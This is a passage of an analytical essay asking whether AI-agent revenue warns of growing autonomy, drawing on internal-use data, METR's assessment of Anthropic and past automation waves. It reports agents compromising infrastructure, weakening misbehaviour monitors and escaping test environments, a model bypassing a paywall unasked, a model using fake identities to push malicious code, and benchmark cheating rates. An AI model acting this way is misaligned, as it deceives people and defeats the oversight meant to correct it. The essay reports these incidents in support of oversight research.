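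Some of these disclosures resemble existing proposals for AI companies' own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies publish a list of the actions their AI systems may take at each level of human approval, and regularly study how well their oversight works. Companies have started to publish related figures. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. OpenAI has reported how often people had to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Neither company has said at what level of these measures it would slow down, and neither set of figures covers customers' use of AI.

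### How companies could game the measure

Once a high figure could bring a fine or a higher insurance premium, companies would have a reason to lower it without supervising more. The easiest way would be to make an employee click "approve" on everything. Users of Claude Code already approve 97% of permission requests, so a record of approvals would make supervision look nearly complete. Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, because they would slow work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic would benefit commercially if there were no such rules, but its experiment with dangerous commands supports the argument.

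Companies could also count AI reviews as review, which would have lowered the unreviewed share of the 33,596 pull requests from 84% to 61% with no additional human review. Or they could keep agent use out of reported agent revenue. A customer could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers and pay no AI company for the work, and an AI company could sell agents as part of a general subscription and report little agent revenue.

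Padding the figures with harmless, well-supervised work would be less effective. Suppose companies spend $40 billion on agents, 20% of it on unreviewed work, and then add $10 billion of carefully reviewed work. The unreviewed share falls to 16%, but unreviewed spending is still $8 billion. This is a good reason to publish the combined measure as well as the share.

Planted faults would expose reviewers who approve work without reading it, if they don't know when to expect the faults. Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter check for AI companies, in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody can, work on it stops until somebody can. The same method could test whether a customer's engineers understood the code they approved, but it would take far more of their time than counting clicks.

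## Can dangerous autonomy appear before sales show it?

An AI company can use a new model for its own research weeks or months before customers can buy it. During that time, the most capable agents in existence may do a great deal of work without earning revenue, and any serious harm they cause would come before the model had sales that could serve as a warning. This is the best argument against using revenue as an early sign of autonomy risk, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show that internal use is now large enough to take the argument seriously.

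### Agents that earn nothing

In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, according to *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published that September. By October, the median was $2,400 a day, and the top tenth of researchers by usage each used about $23,000 or more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI, finds a similar growth rate. OpenAI cautions that some of the increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models or from changes in how the agents behave.

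OpenAI doesn't bill itself, so its internal use doesn't count as revenue. Even if it did, the amount would be small compared with the company's total revenue. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, of whom 900 used $2,400 worth a day and 100 used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, their use would be worth about $1.1 billion, or roughly 2% of OpenAI's run rate of nearly $50 billion.

One person also has to keep track of more agent work than before. In mid-August, OpenAI's researchers together ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the October figure at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent two hours a day supervising would have less than three minutes for each hour of agent work.

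The agents also need less help. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that they finished without anyone stepping in doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain the whole rise. These figures also count only interventions while the agent is working, and a researcher may still check the result before using it.

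OpenAI researchers said in a survey that they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to their agents for three months. This trade resembles a partial version of the Automated Coder test. The survey had only 101 respondents and the trade was hypothetical, but the result suggests that agents have become very valuable to researchers without replacing them.

People still make the most important decisions. OpenAI reports that its staff choose research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. The Rundown AI relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but a person still supervises that work.

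Supervision inside AI companies has failed, though. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. After a related incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it also put a two-week pause on one kind of training for the models it planned to release next. In October, it disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI. In a three-week exercise, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, according to an account linked in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected live systems.

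None of this was visible in revenue. OpenAI's run rate rose by about 35% between the start of July and late August, so someone watching sales would have seen only strong growth.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Internal use can also speed up the development of more capable agents. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews to find out whether this was happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

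METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The AI Futures Project's estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold follows roughly from these figures:

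speed-up from AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November.

The group responded with new forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. A company with such a system would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029, and the others expected it later. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

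Lifland and colleagues reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of the August model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
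| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The method in the first row bases the new date only on simulations that match METR's estimate, which are fewer than 40 of every 1,000 that Kokotajlo's model runs. A set this small probably includes runs in which several inputs were extreme at once. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later because the speed-up started higher and so grew less steeply.

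### What the revision says about revenue

The August forecast used revenue as well as time horizon and coding uplift, but it did not predict METR's finding. The error may have come from the model of research progress that all three methods shared, so it doesn't test revenue on its own. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

Anthropic's accounts provide a more direct test. If each point of capability had kept multiplying revenue by the same amount, doubling the pace of model improvement would have squared the company's yearly growth factor. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold from 2024 to 2025, so at twice the pace of progress it should then have grown about 144-fold in a year. Instead, it grew about twelvefold again between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

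A company that already earns billions can't easily grow 144-fold, and a shortage of computing power would hold back sales however good the models were. Revenue can therefore fail to reflect even a doubling of the pace of progress. The more recent figures were misleading, because revenue growth slowed between the end of July and the end of October, while METR was inside Anthropic gathering evidence of an acceleration. A forecaster who relied on revenue would have moved their forecast dates later, just before the AI Futures Project moved its own much earlier.

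Unreleased models explain part of the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration became hard to deny only once the chart included Anthropic's internal models. Revenue doesn't reflect unreleased models either, because customers can't pay to use them.

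Some of Anthropic's internal information did change early. In August, the company's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning threshold if AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of July 15, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In July, estimates of Claude Code's revenue were almost flat. Anthropic's total revenue was still rising quickly, as it had for years, so it didn't show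 the change either.

### How much could METR be wrong?

The finding depends heavily on how METR measures progress. Its estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the historical rate, and the estimate that includes models from all developers is 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

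The size of AI's contribution is even less certain, because METR had to judge how much of the acceleration would have happened without AI. METR thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. The table shows how much the speed-up from AI varies with the two inputs.

| Pace compared with the past | AI's share of the acceleration | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.32 |
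| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 2.44 |

A speed-up of 1.3 would have been much less surprising, since Mowshowitz mentions that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. So the case for a drastic revision depends on the larger speed-ups in the table.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR took no payment and could disclose that there were redactions, which makes its judgment more trustworthy than a company's own. But the redactions could hide weaknesses in the argument or further support for it, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

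Cotra (2026) offers a consistency check in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from using more computing power for training and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If computing power still adds one, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from better methods, so AI must make the search for better methods about three times as fast.

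Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labor:

labor uplift = 3² = 9

With other plausible starting values, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9. She then raises the figure to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further discovery takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which is consistent with that.

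The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was then seeing. Its staff were reporting an average of 4, which implies a requirement of about 40, far above the reported 12. Redwood Research doubts that estimate, arguing in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a 40-fold speed-up of labor would far more than double progress. If Redwood is right, the reported 12 is compatible with METR's estimate, but if Anthropic was right in the spring, either staff are underestimating their uplift or something else explains much of the acceleration.

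METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. OpenAI staff said that people came up with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. So a company can benefit greatly from internal agents while people still direct them. METR's finding is stronger evidence that capability will rise quickly than that people have already stopped reviewing the work.

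### When companies hold models back

The link between capability and sales weakens further when a company delays a release or decides against one. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

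Under these rules, a new model could start doing research inside Anthropic two weeks after it was ready, while most customers waited until the filters were ready. If that took six months and capability kept rising by 15 ECI points a year, the company's best internal model would be 7.5 points ahead of its best public one. On the historical curve, that difference corresponds to 3.2 times as much revenue, but the increase would not appear until the release. A forecaster could then mistake the jump in revenue for a sudden advance in capability, when the advance had happened six months earlier.

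Revenue might even fall during the pause. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so customers who want the newest model could move to a rival. Total industry revenue would fall by less, because those customers would still be spending money with the rival. But if several leading companies held back models at once, the industry total would also stop reflecting what the best models could do.

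A company can pause sales without doing less internal work. When OpenAI found early evidence in August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it allowed work on the model only in more secure environments. The computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% the following week. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. The restriction therefore reduced research far less than it reduced the use of Astra.

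Still, withholding a model protects the public from some kinds of harm. Criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach, and an inexperienced customer can't connect it to a payment system. Flat revenue during a pause would correctly indicate that customers were no more exposed than before, and would be misleading only about what was happening inside the company.

### Does harm follow the volume of work?

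Expected harm depends on three things:

expected harm = unreviewed actions × chance that an action goes badly wrong × damage when it does

Revenue is a rough guide to how many actions agents take, but it reveals almost nothing about how often those actions fail or how much harm each failure does. Suppose customers' agents take a billion unreviewed actions a year, one in a million goes badly wrong, and each failure costs $10,000, for a total of $10 million. An AI company's internal agents take only 10 million actions and fail at the same rate, which means ten failures. If each costs $1 million, perhaps because an agent damages the company's research systems, the total is also $10 million. If one of them ruins the safeguards of a model that millions of people later use, the internal failures could do far more harm than all the failures of customers' agents combined.

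Several known incidents happened in tests or internal projects rather than in paid work. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 alleged incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. Anthropic has confirmed that Claude, without being asked to, got around a paywall to collect public vote counts during an internal statistics project. It did not access individual voters' records. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny lists both Claude cases.

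These incidents show that agents can reach outside systems before anyone has bought them. They can't show that internal agents are more dangerous than customers' agents, because AI companies test their models in ways that provoke bad behavior and keep detailed logs. A shop whose agent made the same kind of mistake might never notice it or have reason to disclose it.

Some models are also far more likely to misbehave than others. In early December, the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

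| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

At these rates, Astra would cheat 8,000 times in a million runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would reach that number in fewer than 13,000. A customer who switched between them could change the amount of cheating almost 80-fold without changing the number of tasks. A company's total revenue wouldn't help estimate cheating either, since the rates for two of Google's own models differ by a factor of eight. Ordinary work probably gives agents fewer temptations to cheat than the scenarios do, and most cheating on a task isn't dangerous. But cheating makes it harder for a reviewer to tell finished work from work that only looks finished.

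Low rates of misbehavior today may not last either. In October, METR reviewed another section of Anthropic's risk report, on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

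If the risk is low because models have limited capability, it could rise as soon as a much better model starts work inside the company. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect such a rise. It had raised a similar concern in May about Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. It recommended that Anthropic report more measures that would change ahead of AI progress.

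### What sales still measure

Most agents work for customers, and most of the potential for everyday harm lies in that work. In the example of OpenAI's 1,000 researchers, the researchers' use of agents was worth about a fiftieth of the company's sales. If a faulty agent deletes a company's invoices or sends a patient the wrong appointment, somebody has probably paid to use that agent. Each such failure may do little harm, but together they could do more harm than a single serious incident in a laboratory.

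Agents already fail in this way. In the surveys described earlier, some companies said they had lost visibility or control over what their agents were allowed to do, and programmers reported that agents did more than expected. The surveys show that customers are exposed to these failures, but none counted the resulting losses.

Rising sales are a useful sign of growing losses from agent failures, but only if one also knows how often agents fail. Suppose customers' agents complete 100 million unreviewed jobs a year and one in 10,000 causes a loss, for a total of 10,000 losses. If the work grows fivefold and a better model halves the failure rate, annual losses rise to 25,000 even though each job is less likely to cause one.

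The kind of customer also matters. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. More than 10% of users managed at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who requested at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since January. People in other occupations seldom have the automatic tests and code reviews that programmers use to catch an agent's mistakes, so new users in those occupations may add more risk per dollar spent than programmers did.

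A fault that an AI company misses before releasing a model can also cause both failures inside the company and losses for its customers. Anthropic's customers switch to new models so quickly that a fault in a popular one could reach much of their work within half a year. Revenue broken down by model, unlike total revenue, would show how far the fault had spread and which industries depended on the model.

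## What happened to sales and human supervision in earlier automation waves?

AI agents have been through only one surge in sales, but companies have automated skilled work before. Expert systems, office scripts, driverless cars and elevators show how sales or investment grew and when people stopped supervising the machines. There is no good evidence in any of the four cases that a rise in sales came shortly before supervision ended.

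### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. One rule might be that if an order includes a certain circuit board and a cabinet has a free slot of the right type, the board goes in that slot. In the early 1980s, supporters hoped that a program with a few hundred such rules could match a doctor or an engineer.

Investment came quickly, with about $1 billion in 1985 alone, according to estimates cited in *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). Many buyers also needed Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language most AI researchers used. The market for these machines grew from $85 million in 1985 to $200 million in 1986, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on 1980s AI companies.

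The most famous expert system was XCON, also known as R1. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to work out how to fit together the 90 or so components in a typical order. McDermott, who developed XCON, describes its early years in *The Formative Years* (1981). In late 1979, six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. DEC began using it regularly in January 1980, but the employee who had previously configured the machines became the program's "supervisor" and checked each diagram it produced before technicians built anything from it.

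The checks were necessary. DEC had expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right, but between May and December 1980 factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of them. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups. One group was false alarms, and another was errors in data that people had entered. The other three, covering roughly 24% of orders, were faults in the program's rules or its descriptions of components.

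XCON improved, and DEC came to depend on it. *R1 And Beyond*, a winter 1985 account by DEC employee Polit, reports that XCON configured every VAX-11 computer the company made in the United States. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved over $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Textbooks of the time credited XCON with eliminating a long review and testing stage, so one kind of human checking ended. Polit doesn't mention whether a supervisor still read the diagrams.

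Meanwhile, maintaining the rules became a large job. XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it and 2,500 by the time Polit wrote. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports 6,200 rules, of which about half changed every year, or around 60 a week. In 1980, DEC planned for 12 people to maintain XCON. By 1989, it had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

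The upkeep was still worthwhile for DEC. If each of those 59 people cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, far less than the claimed savings. Other companies had also bought software to replace experts, then had to hire new experts to maintain it. Few had a problem valuable enough to justify a team like DEC's, and AI specialists were scarce and expensive. Communications of the ACM gives this as the main reason the market collapsed.

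Another reason Lisp machine sales fell was that ordinary workstations became good enough to run the same kind of software for much less money. By 1987, nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one, and the price of a machine from Symbolics, the market leader, had dropped from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Its rival Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993.

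Hardware sales boomed in 1986, but experts did not soon hand over their decisions. Phillips found that many more expert systems reached the prototype stage than went into use. A $100,000 machine added the same amount to sales whether a bank used it to try out an idea or to approve loans. Some sales also depended on a single customer. Applied Expert Systems, which made financial planning software, lost most of its $8 million to $9 million in revenue in a day when an insurance company stopped selling tax shelters after a change in tax law.

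### Robotic process automation

Robotic process automation is software that repeats the clicks and keystrokes of an office worker. A script might open each invoice that arrives by email, copy the total into the accounting system and file the message.

UiPath, which sells software for building these scripts, grew very fast at first. Its revenue rose 81% to $607.6 million in the year to January 2021, SiliconANGLE (2021) reported from its stock market filing. By then it had 7,968 customers, including 63% of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, according to Renaissance Capital (2021). Existing customers were also buying more. Tunguz's analysis of the filing found that the average customer's yearly contract roughly quadrupled in three years, from $17,900 to $72,500.

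UiPath's growth then slowed sharply. In September 2021 the company reported that the yearly value of its subscriptions had risen 60% to $726.5 million. By January 2025 that value had reached $1.666 billion, but it had grown only 14% in a year, and quarterly revenue had grown only 5%.

These scripts never needed the kind of supervision that an agent does, so it is hard to date when supervision ended. Somebody decides every step in advance, and the script can't deviate from them. A company can therefore let it run overnight from the first day without relying on software to make decisions.

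People still do the work that the script can't. In one of Tunguz's examples, a script reads a customer's email, finds the order and shows the details to a support worker, who deals with the customer. UiPath also sells tools for monitoring and maintaining scripts, which customers need because a script can fail when a software update moves a button.

The amount of human work depends on how often a case comes up that the script wasn't written for. Suppose a company processes 100,000 invoices a month, the script can't handle 3% of them, and a clerk needs five minutes to sort out each exception. The clerks spend 250 hours a month on exceptions. If the company triples the number of invoices and the share of exceptions stays the same, they spend 750 hours. UiPath's sales would rise whether that share fell or stayed the same, so its revenue can't show whether customers needed people less.

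Revenue also responded to events that had little to do with the product's abilities. During the COVID pandemic, retailers and hotels cut their spending on automation while hospitals and governments increased theirs, according to Fortune (2021). One hospital automated patient registration at a drive-up testing center. The purchase was useful in an emergency, but a forecaster couldn't have learned much from it about how far hospitals trusted software with medical decisions.

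### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, removed the human driver long before it had large sales. It began testing cars on public roads in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017, and it opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. In August 2024, when Waymo was providing 100,000 paid rides a week, *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024) still described meaningful revenue as a future possibility. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue was about $125 million at the end of that year.

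Many people expected driverless taxis much sooner than they arrived. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million on the road in 2020. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that in the first half of 2026, Tesla's service operated only in Austin, where a few cars ran without a human safety monitor. Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver by then.

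Waymo could sell rides on a large scale only after it had removed the safety driver, because a supervised robotaxi is a bad business. Sacra puts Waymo's annualized revenue at $355 million in February 2026, when the company was providing about 400,000 rides a week, which works out to about $17 a ride. A safety driver who earned $25 an hour and covered two rides an hour would cost $12.50 a ride, leaving only about $4.50 for the car, its sensors and its electricity. In contrast, a company can profit from a coding agent while an engineer reads every change.

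Investors funded Waymo through the years in between. Waymo (2026) announced in February that it had raised $16 billion. Its parent company, Alphabet, contributed $13 billion of that, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2026). A company with a rich parent doesn't need sales to finance autonomy, so low sales don't show that autonomy is far away.

Waymo's sales grew quickly once the driver was gone. Weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, Oh reports for Sherwood News. Rides still depended on local permission as well as on the technology. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that Waymo can sometimes start selling rides within months of mapping a city, but that expansion is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Remote staff still advise cars that get stuck, although nobody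 watches every mile.

A single accident can also reverse the process. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi, which dragged the pedestrian. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, and the company stopped its driverless service nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Nobody could have predicted this reversal from rising ride numbers at Cruise.

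By late 2026, Waymo's sales figures and its mileage had begun to diverge. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo said it was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. According to FutureSearch, it has reported only "over half a million" since March. Over roughly the same period, its driverless mileage rose by about 50%, from 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter to 6 million by November 24. "Over half a million" may conceal some growth, and some of the extra miles may come from cars without passengers. But every mile exposes people outside the cars to risk, whether or not it is paid for, so anyone who followed only the published ride count would have missed much of the increase in that risk.

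Revenue is a poor measure of autonomy across industries. Waymo has about 4,000 cars driving passengers through 14 cities, yet its estimated revenue in February was less than half of one percent of Anthropic's run rate in October.

### Automatic elevators

For several decades after elevators that worked without an operator went on sale, most large buildings still employed operators. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* dates the development of push-button control, which made a trained operator unnecessary, to between 1886 and 1895. According to an article on traffic control systems in the same series, the first customers were owners of private houses, followed by owners of small apartment buildings.

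Automating elevators was harder in a busy office building, because several elevators had to answer calls from many floors at once. In the next part of the series, Gray describes how engineers at the elevator maker Otis completed one of the first automatic systems for this in early 1925. According to the elevator engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted in The Health Care Blog, automatic doors arrived in 1948 and the first operatorless elevator in 1950, in an office building in Dallas. He presumably means the first in a large commercial building, since small buildings had had operatorless elevators for half a century.

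Habit therefore only partly explains why operators kept their jobs for 60 years. Some of the technology needed in large buildings came late, and trust mattered too. Gizmodo quotes Gray describing passengers who walked into an elevator, saw no operator and walked out again to look for one. Operators still did some essential tasks as elevators became more automatic, and Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* adds that their presence made passengers feel secure.

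A strike gave owners another reason to automate. In September 1945, New York's elevator operators stopped work, which showed owners that a few operators could close a skyscraper. Gizmodo reports that the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes. Those figures may be too high, because the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945), a report from the fifth day, mentions only thousands of idle workers and losses of millions of dollars.

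The operators nevertheless kept their jobs in some buildings for nearly 20 more years. A 1960s news item retold by Realtime1960s reports that the Empire State Building still employed 100 operators for its 74 elevators. Its managers planned to have 58 automatic elevators by the end of 1965, at a cost of $2 million, and to dismiss 65 operators. They expected to recover the money within five years, which implies savings of about $6,150 a year for each operator:

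$2,000,000 / (65 × 5) ≈ $6,150

In some buildings, people supervised elevators in a new way after the operators left. The same item describes a doorman on East 61st Street who watched the elevators on screens in the lobby. When he saw a stranger in one, he went after the man and threw him out. He had moved from being present to monitoring, much as experienced users of coding agents do.

Elevator sales would have been little help in predicting any of this. A new office tower needed elevators whether or not it employed operators, so a construction boom could raise sales without putting any operators out of work. Even sales of more automatic models would have been misleading, because many buildings bought better controls but kept their operators.

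### Why supervision ended when it did

The severity of mistakes alone doesn't explain the order of events. A mistake by XCON might leave a computer without a cable, while a mistake by a driverless car can kill somebody. Yet DEC employed a supervisor for XCON, while Waymo had none in the car at a comparable stage of regular service. The table shows some other differences.

| Technology | What came first | Likely cost of a mistake | How people could check the work |
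|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | boom and collapse in sales, before most systems were in regular use | from a factory delay to a bad medical diagnosis | an expert read the output |
| Office scripts | unattended use, but only of steps fixed in advance | usually a wrong record or a late payment | staff dealt with exceptions |
| Driverless cars | end of the safety driver, before large sales | injury or death | a driver watched constantly, or the company compared crash records |
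| Elevators | working technology, decades before operators left | injury or death | an operator rode along, and later a doorman could watch a screen |

Checking took much less time for some of these technologies than for others. In DEC's test, the experts took eight hours to check the first order, two hours for the second, and about an hour for each of the rest. That much checking might be worthwhile for a very expensive computer. A safety driver has to watch the road for the whole trip, so checking takes as long as driving. The longer a check takes compared with the work itself, the more a company gains by ending it, provided the company can find other evidence that the machine is safe.

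Waymo could collect that evidence because miles of driving are fairly similar. Oh reports that Waymo's cars had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025, and the company can compare their crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance. Coding has no similarly uniform unit of work, so a thousand successful changes to a website's colors don't show that an agent can safely alter the code that handles payments.

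Liability also influences who decides to end human supervision and how carefully they decide. Waymo designs the driving system and runs the taxi service, so it can expect to pay if it removes the driver too early. The maker of a coding agent may choose the default setting, but the customer often loses the data or money when something goes wrong. The maker therefore has less to lose from ending supervision too soon, though it still risks its reputation. Owners of buildings with elevators paid the operators and also had to deal with injured passengers, so they weighed the savings against the danger.

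Trust depends on whether the product keeps improving without much effort from the customer. Expert systems improved only when specialists wrote more rules, and each new rule made the whole set harder to change. Customers of AI agents get a better model every few months without having to build it. This is the strongest reason not to expect agent sales to collapse as expert system sales did. But customers still maintain their agents' instructions, tests and permissions, which could also become a burden.

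### Do organizations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly AI's capabilities improve. They expect models to improve quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

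Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They also ask how to make testing faster. They criticize people who want to keep existing institutions exactly as they are, and cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the case for slow adoption at greater length, and argues that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

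XCON supports their view. McDermott thought that explaining the program to the growing number of people who used it took more effort than the AI itself. In July 1980, a factory manager complained that XCON was less helpful than it might be because it added missing components to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, since DEC had wanted the program partly to do that. But when the factory received an incomplete order, its staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest. Although XCON was right about the missing parts, somebody had to change it to produce a second version of each incomplete order that fit the way the factory worked.

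One could reply that agents don't have to wait for organizations in the same way. An owner who wanted automatic elevators had to rebuild the machinery, and Waymo has to map each city, but people can get agents through software already on their computers. When Anthropic made automatic approval the default in August 2026, customers didn't have to buy or install anything. Agents have also outgrown earlier products. UiPath's subscriptions were worth $1.67 billion a year about two decades after the company was founded. A year later, Claude Code alone had passed $2.5 billion.

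The reply is convincing about how fast people buy agents and how fast individual users can change the way they supervise them, since a programmer can accept a new default in seconds. It is less convincing about companies, where code review has so far become slower and stricter after they adopted agents. A bank, for example, may need its lawyers, auditors and insurers to agree before it lets code that nobody has read handle payments.

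The two sides make different predictions about the next few years. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, companies will reduce internal review gradually, long after spending on agents has risen, and at very different times in different industries. Revenue could then rise years before review falls, but the gap would vary too much to show when to act. If the reply is right, many companies will reduce review at once, within weeks or months of product updates, and spending might not rise beforehand.

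### Why famous cases can mislead

We can't tell from these four histories how often automation fails or how long supervision usually lasts, because people remember unusual cases. Phillips says she chose the AI companies of the 1980s because failures outnumbered successes, which made them useful for finding lessons for entrepreneurs but not for estimating a failure rate. People she interviewed also said they stopped calling a program artificial intelligence once it succeeded.

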